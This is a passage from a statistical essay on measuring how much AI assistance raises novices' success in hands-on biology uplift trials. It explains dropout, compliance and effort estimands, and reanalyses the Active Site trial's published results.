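Without monotonicity, researchers don't know how many always-stayers there are. Twenty people quit the AI arm, so up to 20 of the 60 control stayers might have quit if given AI. Each arm therefore has between 40 and 60 always-stayers. If there are 40, they could account for 0 to 27 of the successes with AI and 0 to 18 of those without it.

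| Assumptions | Effect among always-stayers, in points |
|---|---|
| Neither | −45 to +67.5 |
| Dominance only | −11.3 to +37.5 |
| Monotonicity only | −18.3 to +15 |
| Both | +3.75 to +15 |

If the two arms' dropout rates add up to 100% or more, there may be no always-stayers, and the data cannot bound the effect.

Small violations of monotonicity also matter. If 5 people per 100 would stay only without the AI, there are 55 always-stayers in each arm, and the bounds run from −29.1 to +25.5 points. A developer with a threshold of 20 points could conclude that the effect is below it under strict monotonicity, but not with these bounds. Exit interviews in the AI arm can indicate how common it is for people to leave because of the AI.

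Bounds can exclude the true effect when the assumptions behind them are false. In Rubin's example, monotonicity and dominance are both false. The true effect is +200 points, but the bounds are −150 to 0 under monotonicity and −50 to 0 when dominance is added.

Another stratum requires no trimming. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, a paper on psychological and behavioral programs delivered online, suggests studying people who would complete the program if assigned to it, whatever they would do in the other arm. The equivalent here is the 80% who would stay if given AI. If quitting counts as failure and monotonicity holds, people outside this stratum fail in both arms, so the whole 9-point effect of assignment comes from people inside it. The effect among them is 9/0.8, or 11.25 points. This is a reasonable estimand for an attacker who would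 persist with AI's help but might have given up without it.

### The effect among compliers

Staying in the trial does not guarantee using the AI, and being in the control arm does not prevent it. Suppose that in another trial nobody quits, but 80% of the AI arm and 20% of the control arm use AI. The success rates are again 27% and 18%. The hidden strata now concern use:

| Principal stratum | People per 100 in each arm | Success if assigned to AI | Success if assigned to control |
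|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers: use AI only if assigned to it | 60 | 30% | 15% |
| Always-takers: use AI in either arm | 20 | 40% | 40% |
| Never-takers: use AI in neither arm | 20 | 5% | 5% |

A per-protocol analysis would compare the 80 people in the AI arm who used AI with the 80 in the control arm who did not. Their success rates are 32.5% and 12.5%, a difference of 20 points, although AI raises compliers' success rate by only 15 points. The difference is larger because the AI group includes the able always-takers and the control group includes the never-takers, who do badly with or without AI. Selecting people by use overstates uplift here, whereas selecting them by attendance understated it in the invented trial.

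Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, showed how to estimate the effect on compliers without identifying which participants are compliers. The effect of assignment is the average of the effects in the three strata, weighted by their size. Always-takers use AI in both arms and never-takers in neither, so if assignment affects outcomes only through AI use, it has no effect on either group. The 9-point effect of assignment must then be 60% of the effect on compliers, because they make up 60% of participants.

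The share of compliers is also observable. Users in the AI arm are compliers and always-takers, while users in the control arm are always-takers alone. Subtracting 20% from 80% leaves 60%. In general:

Effect among compliers = (E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]) / (P[use | A = 1] − P[use | A = 0])

In the example, the effect among compliers is 9/0.6, or 15 points. Dividing by 0.6 also widens the confidence interval. With 100 people per arm, the interval runs from about −2.5 to 20.5 points for the effect of assignment, and from about −4 to 34 points for the effect among compliers.

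The same calculation partly corrects the earlier example of dilution, in which a developer with a threshold of 10 points obtained an estimate of 7.2. In that example, 75% of the AI arm and 15% of the control arm used AI. Dividing 7.2 by the difference, 0.6, gives 12 points, which is above the threshold. This is still below the determined user's 15 points because some people left for exams, which the calculation doesn't correct for.

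This method needs its own monotonicity assumption, that nobody would use AI if assigned to control but refuse it if assigned to AI. Imbens and Angrist consider this plausible in trials where people decide for themselves whether to comply. An exception might be someone who would refuse the trial's AI because she dislikes its unfamiliar interface, but would secretly use her own chatbot at home if assigned to control. A few such people would matter little unless the difference in use between the arms were small.

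### When assignment matters apart from use

The exclusion restriction is the assumption that assignment affects results only through use. Randomization does not guarantee it, as Imbens and Angrist point out, and the data cannot confirm it. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) shows that the ratio is the average effect among compliers if the assumptions hold; otherwise it is only a ratio of two effects of assignment.

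Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, argues that in some common situations the restriction is likely to fail among always-takers and never-takers. In AI trials, it could fail for both groups. An always-taker in the control arm may secretly use a free chatbot a few times, whereas in the AI arm she would have a stronger model all day. Suppose that, as a result, always-takers succeed 40% of the time in the AI arm but 25% in the control arm, while the trial's overall rates remain 27% and 18%. Always-takers then contribute 3 of the 9 points. The true effect among compliers is 6/0.6, or 10 points, but the formula still gives 15.

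Never-takers' results can also depend on their arm. Those in the AI arm may learn some biology from an introductory course or get the AI's advice from other participants, and those in the control arm may become demoralized or try to compete with the AI arm. A drug trial can prevent most such reactions by giving the control arm a placebo, but people assigned to work without a chatbot know that they don't have one.

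The definition of use can also violate the restriction. If people count as users only when they consult the AI on more than 80% of tasks, perhaps 40% of the AI arm and 10% of the control arm would qualify. The formula would then give 9/0.3, or 30 points, which is too high because people who used AI on half their tasks count as non-users even though it helped them. Counting any use avoids this error, but the estimate then averages over light and heavy use.

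The same formula does not work for dropout, where researchers would divide the effect of assignment by the difference in retention. In the invented trial, this would give 9/(0.8 − 0.6), or 45 points. The calculation assumes that AI has no effect on always-stayers, but that effect is what the researchers want to estimate. Rubin makes this objection and finds that the formula gives 600 points in the drug example, a number he calls "unrelated to anything real."

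Compliers use AI only when they are allowed to, so even a sound estimate of the effect among them may not apply to an attacker who would obtain AI regardless of the rules. Such an attacker is an always-taker, and the trial contains no information about how always-takers would do without AI. If they are better at using AI than compliers are, the effect among compliers could understate how much AI helps such an attacker. Preventing contamination is therefore better than correcting for it, because a control arm with no access to AI turns would-be always-takers into compliers and shows how they do without it.

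### Whether determined actors resemble always-stayers

Many statisticians object to basing decisions on people nobody can identify. Fleming and colleagues add that a doctor choosing a treatment cannot know which stratum a patient belongs to. In a panel discussion, *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen made a similar complaint about a vaccine trial that studied people who would catch HIV with or without the vaccine: "You have no idea who those individuals are." He worried that nobody would know who they were in the next population either, since behavior can change once a trial's results are known. He regarded the compliers' effect as less of a problem, at least in blinded trials whose control arm cannot get the treatment. Uplift trials are not blinded, and people in their control arms can often get the AI.

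Another objection is that the stratum may be very small or empty. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* notes that an effect in such a stratum has an unclear role in decisions, and that estimating it as a single number requires assumptions no experiment could falsify. Bounds avoid some of those assumptions but give a less definite answer. ICH suggests reporting the stratum's size, which in the invented trial is 60% of participants assuming monotonicity and between 40% and 60% without that assumption.

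On the same panel, Devan Mehrotra defended the approach, which his team had used for the main analysis of the HIV vaccine trial. Whether a stratum is relevant depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to know how much it would help people of a particular kind, and can use an effect among always-stayers if attackers are of that kind. The developer does not have to sort individual users into strata, as a doctor would have to sort patients. Rubin gives a medical precedent in which trials often enroll sicker patients than those who later take the drug, so the patients who would survive under either assignment may best represent its future users.

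Always-stayers persist without AI, as determined attackers would by definition, but they persist with a particular study, at its hours and for its wage, so the resemblance may be limited. Someone may attend every session because she needs the money, and a man with a fierce grievance might miss half of them because he has a job. Doubling the pay would also change who counts as an always-stayer.

Attackers do not enroll in trials, so researchers cannot directly test how closely always-stayers resemble them but can test parts of the resemblance. Under monotonicity, everyone who stays in the control arm is an always-stayer, as *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* explains for the equivalent case of survival. The baseline traits of control stayers therefore describe all always-stayers, and researchers can compare these traits with those of the attacker in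 the threat model. If that attacker has laboratory experience and the control stayers are mostly first-year students, the resemblance is poor.

Researchers can calculate the traits of people who stay only with AI by subtraction. Suppose that 40% of control stayers and 35% of AI-arm stayers have prior experience. Always-stayers are three-quarters of the AI-arm stayers, so 20% of the remaining quarter, who stay only with AI, must have prior experience (0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 35). A gap as large as the one between 40% and 20% suggests that the choice of stratum matters. It also supports the dominance assumption, provided that experience predicts success.

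Researchers could also randomize the size of a bonus for staying to the end. If a larger bonus increased the number of always-stayers but the bounds on the AI's effect on them changed little, exactly why participants stayed would seem less important. The trial would have to be large, since each bonus level needs its own AI and control arms, and the bonus would have to reward attendance without changing how hard people work.

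## The effect if nobody quit and effort were equal

The hypothetical strategy is another way to represent a determined attacker. It compares how all participants, not only the always-stayers, would have done with and without AI if nobody had quit. In the invented trial, 29% would have succeeded with AI and 21% without it, a difference of 8 percentage points.

The estimand is E[Y(1, stay)] − E[Y(0, stay)], where Y(1, stay) is the result a participant would get if assigned to AI and kept from quitting, and Y(0, stay) is the result the same participant would get if assigned to control and kept from quitting. Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett (2021), in *Hypothetical estimands in clinical trials*, define it this way and treat the intercurrent event (here, quitting) as an additional, non-randomized treatment. Randomization alone cannot identify this effect because participants decide for themselves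 whether to quit.

### Naming the scenario

The word "somehow" hides a choice of scenario. The table makes up plausible consequences for three possibilities.

| Scenario | What changes | Success with AI | Success without AI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exams, and a laboratory open at all hours | Quitters carry on as before | 29% | 21% | 8 |
| Better pay for attendance | Quitters turn up but make little effort, and half as many of them succeed | 28% | 19.5% | 8.5 |
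| An attacker's motive | Everyone works harder, and every success rate rises by half | 43.5% | 31.5% | 12 |

The trial's data can help with the first two rows but not with the attacker's motive. Every estimator of a hypothetical effect assumes that the people who stayed would have had the same results in the scenario. *The role of post intercurrent event data* (2025) calls this the consistency assumption. It is reasonable if the scenario only extends the opening hours, but it fails if the scenario gives everyone a grievance, because the people who stayed would have worked harder too. A team that wants the 12-point effect has to recruit people who are more motivated or find a way to motivate its participants more.

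Fleming and colleagues also distinguish patients who are forced to keep taking a drug despite its ill effects from patients who never have those effects. In an uplift trial, the equivalents are a participant who keeps working after losing hope and one who never loses hope because her experiments go well. The second participant would probably succeed more often.

A scenario must also specify what happens to the participant's access to the AI. Qu and Lipkovich (2020), in *Implementation of ICH E9 (R1)*, describe three versions for a patient who stops treatment: she continues it to the end, never receives it, or receives it only until the point where she stopped. The last version resembles an attacker whose account the developer suspends in week three and who carries on with what he has already learned. What he could do then is a useful safety question, but it differs from what he could do with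 eight weeks of access.

### Censoring at departure

A time-to-success analysis uses the date on which each participant succeeds. To estimate a hypothetical effect, analysts can censor people when they leave, which means counting them as still trying up to that day and ignoring them afterwards. The Active Site trial used this method in its exploratory analyses of time to success. The calculation for each arm has three steps:

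1. Divide the trial into periods, and at the start of each one count the people who are still working and have not yet succeeded.
2. Calculate the share of those people who do not succeed during the period.
3. Multiply these shares together. One minus the product is the estimated success rate by the end of the trial.

Suppose 6 of the 100 people in the invented trial's control arm succeed in the first four weeks. The 40 quitters then leave, and 12 of the remaining 54 succeed in the last four weeks. The shares who don't succeed in the two periods are 94% and 77.8%. Their product is 73.1%, so the estimated success rate is 26.9%. In the AI arm, 9 of 100 succeed, the 20 quitters leave, and 18 of the remaining 71 succeed, which gives an estimated rate of 32.1%. The estimated difference is 5.2 points, compared with a true difference of 8 points.

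Censoring assumes that people who quit would have had the same chance of later success as the people in their arm who are still working. If they quit because they are failing, censoring overstates their chance of success. If the analysts had instead kept the quitters in the count to the end as not having succeeded, the result would have been 27% against 18%, which is the treatment policy estimate. Two time-to-success curves from the same trial can therefore estimate different effects, and a reader needs to know how the analysis handled quitters to tell which effect a curve shows.

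Censoring is still better than excluding quitters. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024), in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, point out that exclusion also discards what people did before they departed from the plan. In the example, it would discard four weeks in which 40 control participants tried and did not succeed.

### Weighting the people who stay

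Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to participants who stayed despite resembling those who left. The weight for each person who stayed is

1 / P(stay | arm, recorded history)

If one in three people with a certain history stayed, each person who stayed has a weight of 3 and represents herself and two people who left.

The baseline test from the discussion of trimming bounds divided each arm into 50 high scorers and 50 low scorers. Suppose that the control arm's 18 successes were 16 high scorers and 2 low scorers.

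| Group | Stayed, out of 50 | Succeeded | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high scorers | 48 | 22 | 50/48 = 1.04 | 22.9 |
| AI, low scorers | 32 | 5 | 50/32 = 1.56 | 7.8 |
| Control, high scorers | 45 | 16 | 50/45 = 1.11 | 17.8 |
| Control, low scorers | 15 | 2 | 50/15 = 3.33 | 6.7 |

The weighted success rates are 30.7% with AI and 24.4% without it, a difference of 6.3 points. An unweighted comparison of the people who stayed gives 3.75 points. Weighting by test score therefore removes more than half of the error. The rest remains because those who quit would have done worse than those who stayed, even among people with similar scores.

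In a long trial, each person's history can grow weekly to include progress, attendance and mood. Xuan and colleagues describe fitting a model that uses this history to predict, at each visit, who among those still present will leave. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the product of their chances of staying. Someone with a 10% chance of leaving in week one and a 20% chance in week two, who stays through both, has a weight of 1/(0.9 × 0.8), or 1.39. "Stabilized" weights replace the 1 with the chance of staying through both weeks, estimated without her history. If that chance is 90% each week, her weight becomes 0.81/0.72, or 1.13. Weights closer to 1 make the estimate less erratic.

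Large weights are a problem in small trials. In the example, the control arm's 15 remaining low scorers represent 50 people, so one more success among them would raise that arm's estimated rate by 3.3 points. If all the low scorers had quit, nobody would have remained to represent them. That would violate the positivity assumption, which requires everyone to have some chance of staying, whatever their history.

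A trial's own rules can cause the same failure. Suppose researchers send home anyone who hasn't passed the first step by day ten. Nobody with that history continues, so the data contain no information about how such a person would have done if they had stayed. Olarte Parra and colleagues show that weighting then reduces to a plain average of outcomes among the people who remained, which is generally biased. Statistical models can still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating.

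In simulated trials by Xuan and colleagues, weighting did better than simple censoring in most scenarios, even when the analysts adjusted for an imperfect set of traits. The exception was an unusual case in which two traits biased the censored analysis in opposite directions and the errors cancelled out. Something similar could happen in an uplift trial if struggling participants quit and able ones left for better jobs. Adjusting only for struggle would then remove one bias and leave the other with nothing to offset it.

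### Predicting results for the people who left

Analysts can also model who succeeds instead of who leaves. Within each arm, they use the people who stayed to fit a model that predicts success from recorded history. They then use the model to predict a result for everyone in the arm, including the quitters, as if nobody had left, and average the predictions. Causal inference textbooks call this the G-formula.

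With the two test-score groups, this means assuming that all 50 low scorers in the control arm would have succeeded at the rate of the 15 who stayed. The estimates are again 30.7% and 24.4%. With more detailed histories, prediction and weighting can give different answers, because prediction depends on a good model of success and weighting depends on a good model of leaving.

Multiple imputation can do the same calculation by filling in the quitters' results several times. Olarte Parra and colleagues prove that certain missing-data methods are numerically identical to causal inference methods, so switching between them does not protect a team from a doubtful assumption. An imputation model that ignores quitting is appropriate here because the analysis is meant to fill in what quitters would have achieved by staying. The same model would be a mistake if the aim were a treatment policy effect.

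Olarte Parra and colleagues explain that a model can include results collected after people quit if it also includes an indicator for having quit. The model then predicts everyone's result with that indicator set to "did not quit". Including these results may make the estimate more precise, but it adds the risk of modeling the effect of quitting on success incorrectly. Fitting the model only to people who stayed requires fewer assumptions.

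### The shared assumption and how it fails

All these methods assume that the recorded history includes every common cause of quitting and success. This is the missing-at-random assumption again, applied to the results that quitters would have reached had they persisted. *Single-World Intervention Graphs for Defining, Identifying, and Communicating Estimands in Clinical Trials* (2022) shows with causal diagrams that an unobserved common cause is enough to prevent identification, and the trial's data cannot rule out such a cause.

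If the invented trial recorded only each person's arm, the methods would apply the stayers' success rates to everyone and give 33.75% against 30%, instead of 29% against 21%. They would overestimate quitters' success in both arms, but twice as many people quit the control arm, so the error is larger there and the estimated uplift is too small. A developer could mistake the low estimate for reassurance about determined users.

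The assumption is easiest to defend for departures caused by exams. Researchers can record each student's timetable and course load in advance, and two students with equal progress may differ mainly in the date of a chemistry final. The assumption is much harder to defend when people leave because they have lost hope. A participant's sense that she is getting nowhere may predict her failure better than anything in the laboratory's records. Asking participants every week how likely they think they are to succeed would capture some of that sense.

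The complete estimand proposed earlier combines a hypothetical strategy for exams with a treatment policy strategy for light use of the AI. Suppose a heavy course load makes students both use the AI less and leave for exams. According to *Dealing with multiple intercurrent events using hypothetical and treatment policy strategies simultaneously* (2025), analysts who have not measured a common cause like this must include light use, the event handled by treatment policy, when they adjust for departures. If course load also affects success directly, that adjustment is not enough.

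The formula from the tipping-point analysis, 9 + 0.2q₁ − 0.4q₀, also applies here, with q₁ and q₀ as the percentages of quitters in the AI and control arms who would have succeeded if they had persisted. The true values of 10 and 7.5 give an effect of 8 points. If q₁ were 30 and q₀ were 10, the effect would be 11 points, so a developer with a threshold of 10 points would need evidence against that combination.

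### Using only what happened before people left

The while-on-treatment strategy uses quitters' results from before they quit, perhaps the score on the last piece of work they handed in, so researchers don't have to guess what quitters would have done later. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the American edition of the ICH addendum, gives the example of a drug that relieves symptoms in terminally ill patients, where the relief patients had while alive may be the relevant outcome.

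If the outcome is completing the task before leaving, this strategy gives the same 9-point difference as counting quitters as failures. Scores are harder to compare because people who stay longer have more time to improve. Suppose scores start at zero and rise by 5 points a week with or without AI. If everyone in the AI arm stays eight weeks and everyone in the control arm stays six, the average last scores are 40 and 30, and the 10-point gap is due entirely to the extra two weeks.

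Dividing by time would correct this example, since both arms gain 5 points a week, but fails when progress is uneven. If participants gain nothing for four weeks and then 10 points a week, the AI arm averages 5 points a week over eight weeks and the control arm averages 3.3 over six. The FDA edition advises particular care when the event occurs at different rates in the two arms and recommends reporting when the event occurred.

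The people who remain can also differ between groups. Fleming and colleagues imagine a trial in which 75% of patients are vigorous and 25% are frail, and the drug's only effect is to harm the frail, who promptly stop taking it. Most of the remaining observations on the drug then come from vigorous patients, while the control group still includes both kinds, so the drug may look harmless or even helpful. An AI that confused weak participants until they left could look helpful for the same reason.

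Bad outcomes may also follow soon after people stop. In EXSCEL, a trial of the diabetes drug exenatide, Fleming and colleagues report that patients who stopped treatment had major cardiovascular events over the next 30 days at roughly five to ten times the rate of patients who continued. An analysis that ended when treatment did would have missed those events. In an uplift trial, a participant who realizes that her experiment has failed may leave before anyone records the failure.

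Comparing everyone's progress at a fixed early date, before many people have left, is usually a better way to study how AI affects people while they work. Both arms have had the same amount of time by then, and the randomized groups are still nearly intact, but the comparison provides little evidence about later, perhaps harder steps.

### Effort as a cause of the result

Even if nobody quits, AI can change how hard people work. It may keep them working by solving problems that would otherwise have stopped them, or make them complacent enough to leave early.

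*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) provides some evidence that AI can reduce effort. In one of its experiments, 168 people did reading comprehension problems with or without AI, and then everyone did the last three without it. Those who had used AI solved 76% of the last three on average, compared with 89% in the control group, and they skipped more of them. Experiments with mathematics problems found a similar pattern. The tasks were short. The drop also occurred after the researchers took the AI away, so the findings are more relevant to an attacker who loses access than to one who keeps it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports similar self-rated effort in the two arms of the Active Site trial, where participants attended sessions of fixed length for eight weeks.

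The total effect of AI includes any change in effort that AI causes, while the effect at fixed effort excludes it. Statisticians call the effect at fixed effort a controlled direct effect, and *Some Doubly and Multiply Robust Estimators of Controlled Direct Effects* (2020) gives the general definition. For m hours of work, it is E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)], the average difference AI would make if everyone in both arms worked exactly m hours.

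Adding hours worked to a regression is a common shortcut that can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose half the people in each arm are skilled, but nobody has measured skill. Skilled people succeed 60% of the time if they work long hours and 40% if they work short ones. For unskilled people, the rates are 30% and 10%. AI doesn't change anyone's chance of success for the same hours, but it leads unskilled people to work longer.

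| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled half | Long hours, 60% succeed | Long hours, 60% succeed |
| Unskilled half | Long hours, 30% succeed | Short hours, 10% succeed |
| Whole arm | 45% succeed | 35% succeed |

The total effect is 10 points, all of it from the extra hours, so the effect at fixed hours is zero. But a regression on assignment and hours compares the people who worked long hours in each arm. Of these, 45% succeeded with AI and 60% without it, so the regression gives an estimate of −15 points for the effect of AI.

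This happens because everyone who works long hours without AI is skilled, but only half of those who do so with AI are. Skill is worth 30 points, so the difference in skill contributes 30 × (0.5 − 1) = −15 points. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) derives a general version of this calculation and shows that the bias can be of any size and in either direction. It also found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals controlled for, or selected people by, something the treatment could have affected.

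Recording skill would fix the example, but some cases are harder. A participant's early progress may affect both how long she keeps working and whether she succeeds, and AI may affect early progress. Leaving early progress out of the regression confounds the comparison, while including it removes the part of AI's effect that works through early progress. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that adjusting for anything measured after treatment is almost always a bad idea. Researchers can instead weight each participant based on her chance of working the hours she did, given her history up to that point, but they still need to have recorded every common cause of hours and success.

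Controlling hours through the design is safer. A team can schedule the same supervised sessions for everyone, or randomly assign people to 20 or 40 hours as well as to AI or no AI. People may still work at different intensities during those hours, but the comparison between AI and no AI at each allotted length is randomized.

Researchers also have to specify the level at which they hold effort equal. A model that mainly saves reading time might raise the success rate by 15 percentage points for people with 20 hours, but by only 3 for people with 400, who could find the same information themselves. A model that catches mistakes people would never notice might add 15 points in both cases. A trial that allows 20 hours would show the same effect for both models.

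To predict how many more people would succeed after a release, researchers need the total effect, because encouragement from the AI would also help people outside the trial. To predict how much AI would help an attacker who would work full time with or without it, they need the effect with effort fixed at about his hours. The total effect understates what AI could do for him if it makes volunteers complacent, and may overstate it if AI mainly encourages them. Correcting for resentful demoralization in the control arm requires a different hypothetical, in which control participants work as much as they would have if they had never hoped for AI. That may still be less than people with AI would work, so making hours equal would overcorrect.

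### The dispute over hypothetical estimands

Qu and Lipkovich, statisticians at the drug company Eli Lilly, argue that hypothetical strategies should be the usual way to handle intercurrent events. They wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, when quarantines and closed clinics were interrupting treatment in many trials. They point out that a treatment policy effect depends on how each patient happened to change treatment, following personal rules that no protocol specifies. Visits, follow-up and permitted medicines also differ between trials and ordinary care, so the same pattern of changes may never recur. They would reserve treatment policy mainly for pragmatic trials, which imitate ordinary care.

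Fleming and colleagues reject hypothetical strategies for a trial's main analysis, with rare exceptions, because they distrust the untestable assumptions involved and doubt that the answers are useful. In trials for a kidney disease called IgA nephropathy, some investigators wanted to censor patients who began taking SGLT2 inhibitors, a newly approved and effective class of drugs. The patients who start these drugs may differ between the arms. Doctors will also keep prescribing the drugs after the trial, so it is unclear who needs to know what would happen without them.

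Despite their different recommendations, both sides would consider a hypothetical scenario for disruption that has nothing to do with the treatment, such as a pandemic closing a clinic. Fleming and colleagues would not extend this to patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in a trial of a drug that suppresses the immune system, because the drug could have made the infection more likely. By the same test, losing hope would not qualify for a hypothetical scenario in an uplift trial, because AI can easily change who loses hope.

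Official practice is unsettled. NICE and IQWiG disagree about adjusting for patients who switch treatments, and Morga and colleagues report that Australia's drug-funding agency published its own recommendations on switching in 2016. In 2025, Fletcher and colleagues asked ICH to clarify whether all five strategies remain acceptable, since some companies report that regulators request the treatment policy strategy even where the regulators' own clinical guidance calls for a different one.

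The argument that treatment policy reflects real use is weak when the concern is a determined attacker. But the objection about untestable assumptions is at least as strong here, because uplift trials are often small and few measure hope or determination well.

Fleming and colleagues suggest running the trial where the intercurrent event is rare, which avoids much of the problem. To learn how a drug for alcoholic hepatitis works without liver transplants, they would choose hospitals that don't normally offer transplants for that disease, instead of adjusting for transplants afterwards. An uplift team worried about exams could run its trial during the summer vacation. A team worried about participants losing hope could recruit people with a record of finishing long, frustrating projects. It would then rely less on a model of what the quitters would have done.

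## How the biology trials handled dropout and partial participation

Participants have many reasons to leave a hands-on biology trial, because the work takes weeks and most early attempts fail. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the largest such trial so far, the Active Site trial. Its researchers named their estimands using the terms of ICH E9(R1) and published enough counts for readers to calculate several other effects.

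### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly science undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions, working alone and without technical instruction. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol.

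The tasks modeled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. After a warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid, participants attempted three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several generations (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. A fifth task, measuring RNA, opened later. The 77 people in the AI arm could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers switched off. The 76 people in the control arm could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

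The design prevented some of the usual problems. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before random assignment, so the training could not differ between the arms. People who refused random assignment could not join. Participants in different arms worked in separate spaces, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from. However, the models changed during the trial. The AI arm received GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week, so the treatment was access to whatever these three companies offered that summer.

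The main outcome was passing all three core tasks, and the trial used a treatment policy strategy for people who stopped, withdrew or broke the rules. Four of 77 people succeeded with AI (5.2%) and five of 76 without it (6.6%). A one-sided test of whether AI helped gave P = 0.759. The difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9), and the risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). A developer with a threshold of 10 points could take reassurance from the first interval, which stays below it, but the second is compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success.

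Chance causes most of that uncertainty. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. The researchers needed about 150 people and aimed for 160 to allow for attrition. That allowance was small, since 25 people fell short of the attendance rule, but the low success rates reduced the trial's precision far more. Dropout could hardly have hidden a large effect on the main outcome. If the 13 people in the AI arm who fell short had met the rule and passed the core tasks at twice the rate of those who did meet it, the arm would have gained one or two successes, and its success rate would have been about 7%.

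The researchers later fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, which estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives this range as the best estimate of uplift for the average novice. People who left are still counted as not having passed the tasks they never finished, so the model addresses a treatment policy question. The estimate rises from 0.79 to 1.32 because the model also uses results from tasks on which the AI arm did better. Using those results is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree with each task, but the AI arm did slightly worse at molecular cloning (16% against 18%), which the core sequence requires.

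### Who fell outside the per-protocol set

The per-protocol set had 64 people in each arm and excluded 13 from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm. To be included, participants had to attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions, staying for at least 90% of each, or pass all five tasks before the study ended. They also had to use their assigned resources, though a single web search or training event was enough. An independent committee that did not know which arm participants were in applied the rule.

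The researchers describe this set as estimating the effect "under ideal adherence conditions". The rule is based on attendance, though, not AI use, which ranged in total from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The exception for people who pass all five tasks also makes membership depend partly on success. Of two people with the same poor attendance, one could be included and the other excluded because only one had finished. Few people passed every task, so this probably mattered little here, but it would matter in an easier trial.

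Most of the 25 people outside the per-protocol set had probably done substantial work. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, and those in the per-protocol set attended 38.9, so the other 25 must have averaged about 27 (between 24 and 31, allowing for rounding). The 25 included two people assigned to AI who withdrew within 48 hours without opening the tools.

The paper calls these 25 people "non-completers", but they kept credit for tasks they had already passed. Two in each arm passed cell culture, one of the 13 in the AI arm produced the virus, and 16 of the 25 passed the warm-up exercise. The label most likely means that they did not meet the attendance rule, which is how the paper elsewhere defines completing the intervention. None of the 25 passed all three core tasks, so counting them all as failures would not change the main outcome.

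### Cell culture under different estimands

The choice of analysis mattered most for the cell culture task. Among everyone assigned, 53 of 77 people passed with AI (68.8%) and 42 of 76 passed without it (55.3%), a difference of 13.6 points (95% CI −1.8 to 28.1; P = 0.059). In the per-protocol set, 51 of 64 passed with AI (79.7%) and 40 of 64 passed without it (62.5%), a difference of 17.2 points (95% CI 1.5 to 31.8; P = 0.025).

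The two analyses differ because the attendance rule removed 11 of the AI arm's 24 failures but only 10 of the control arm's 34, which raised the AI arm's success rate more. The smaller per-protocol P value is therefore not stronger evidence about the effect of access on everyone assigned. Both P values are one-sided, and a two-sided test would roughly double them. The researchers tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, reasoning that each task reflects a distinct skill. Multiplying the per-protocol P value by four, the simplest correction, gives 0.10.

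Someone worried about a determined attacker may still prefer the effect among people who would have met the attendance rule under either assignment. The trimming method bounds that effect if "staying" means meeting the rule. Attendance was slightly lower in the AI arm (83.1%) than in the control arm (84.2%), so the natural monotonicity assumption is that AI never caused anyone to meet the rule who would otherwise have missed it. Under that assumption, everyone in the AI arm's per-protocol set would have met the rule under either assignment, as would about 63 of the 64 people in the control arm's set. The remaining control participant could have passed or failed, so the effect lies between about 16 and 18 percentage points, ignoring chance.

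Without monotonicity, the data don't determine how many participants were always-stayers, meaning people who would have met the rule whichever arm they were assigned to. At one extreme, everyone who fell short in the AI arm would have met the rule without AI, and everyone who fell short in the control arm would have met it with AI. Always-stayers would then be only 67% of participants. The table shows how the bounds depend on this share.

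| Assumption about attendance | Effect on cell culture among always-stayers, in points |
|---|---|
| AI never made anyone attend | 16 to 18 |
| AI changed attendance in both directions, but 8% of people would have fallen short in either arm | 8 to 30 |
| AI changed attendance in both directions, with no limit | −3 to +45 |
| The same, but always-stayers did at least as well as the others who attended in their arm | +1.5 to +36 |

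The second row seems more realistic than the third, because some people surely missed sessions for reasons unrelated to their assignment, such as illness or a job. The 8% in the second row is about half of those who fell short. Nearly equal attendance does not by itself justify the first row. Records of why each person stopped might have helped to choose between the rows.

There is some evidence against the assumption in the final row. On a 30-point survey of biology experience, the AI arm averaged 5.0 overall and 4.6 in the per-protocol set. The 11 survey respondents in that arm who were not in the per-protocol set must therefore have averaged about 7. More experienced people may have been more likely to leave the AI arm, although 11 people is too few to be confident. Experience did not predict success at cell culture, so the people who left were not obviously stronger or weaker at the task.

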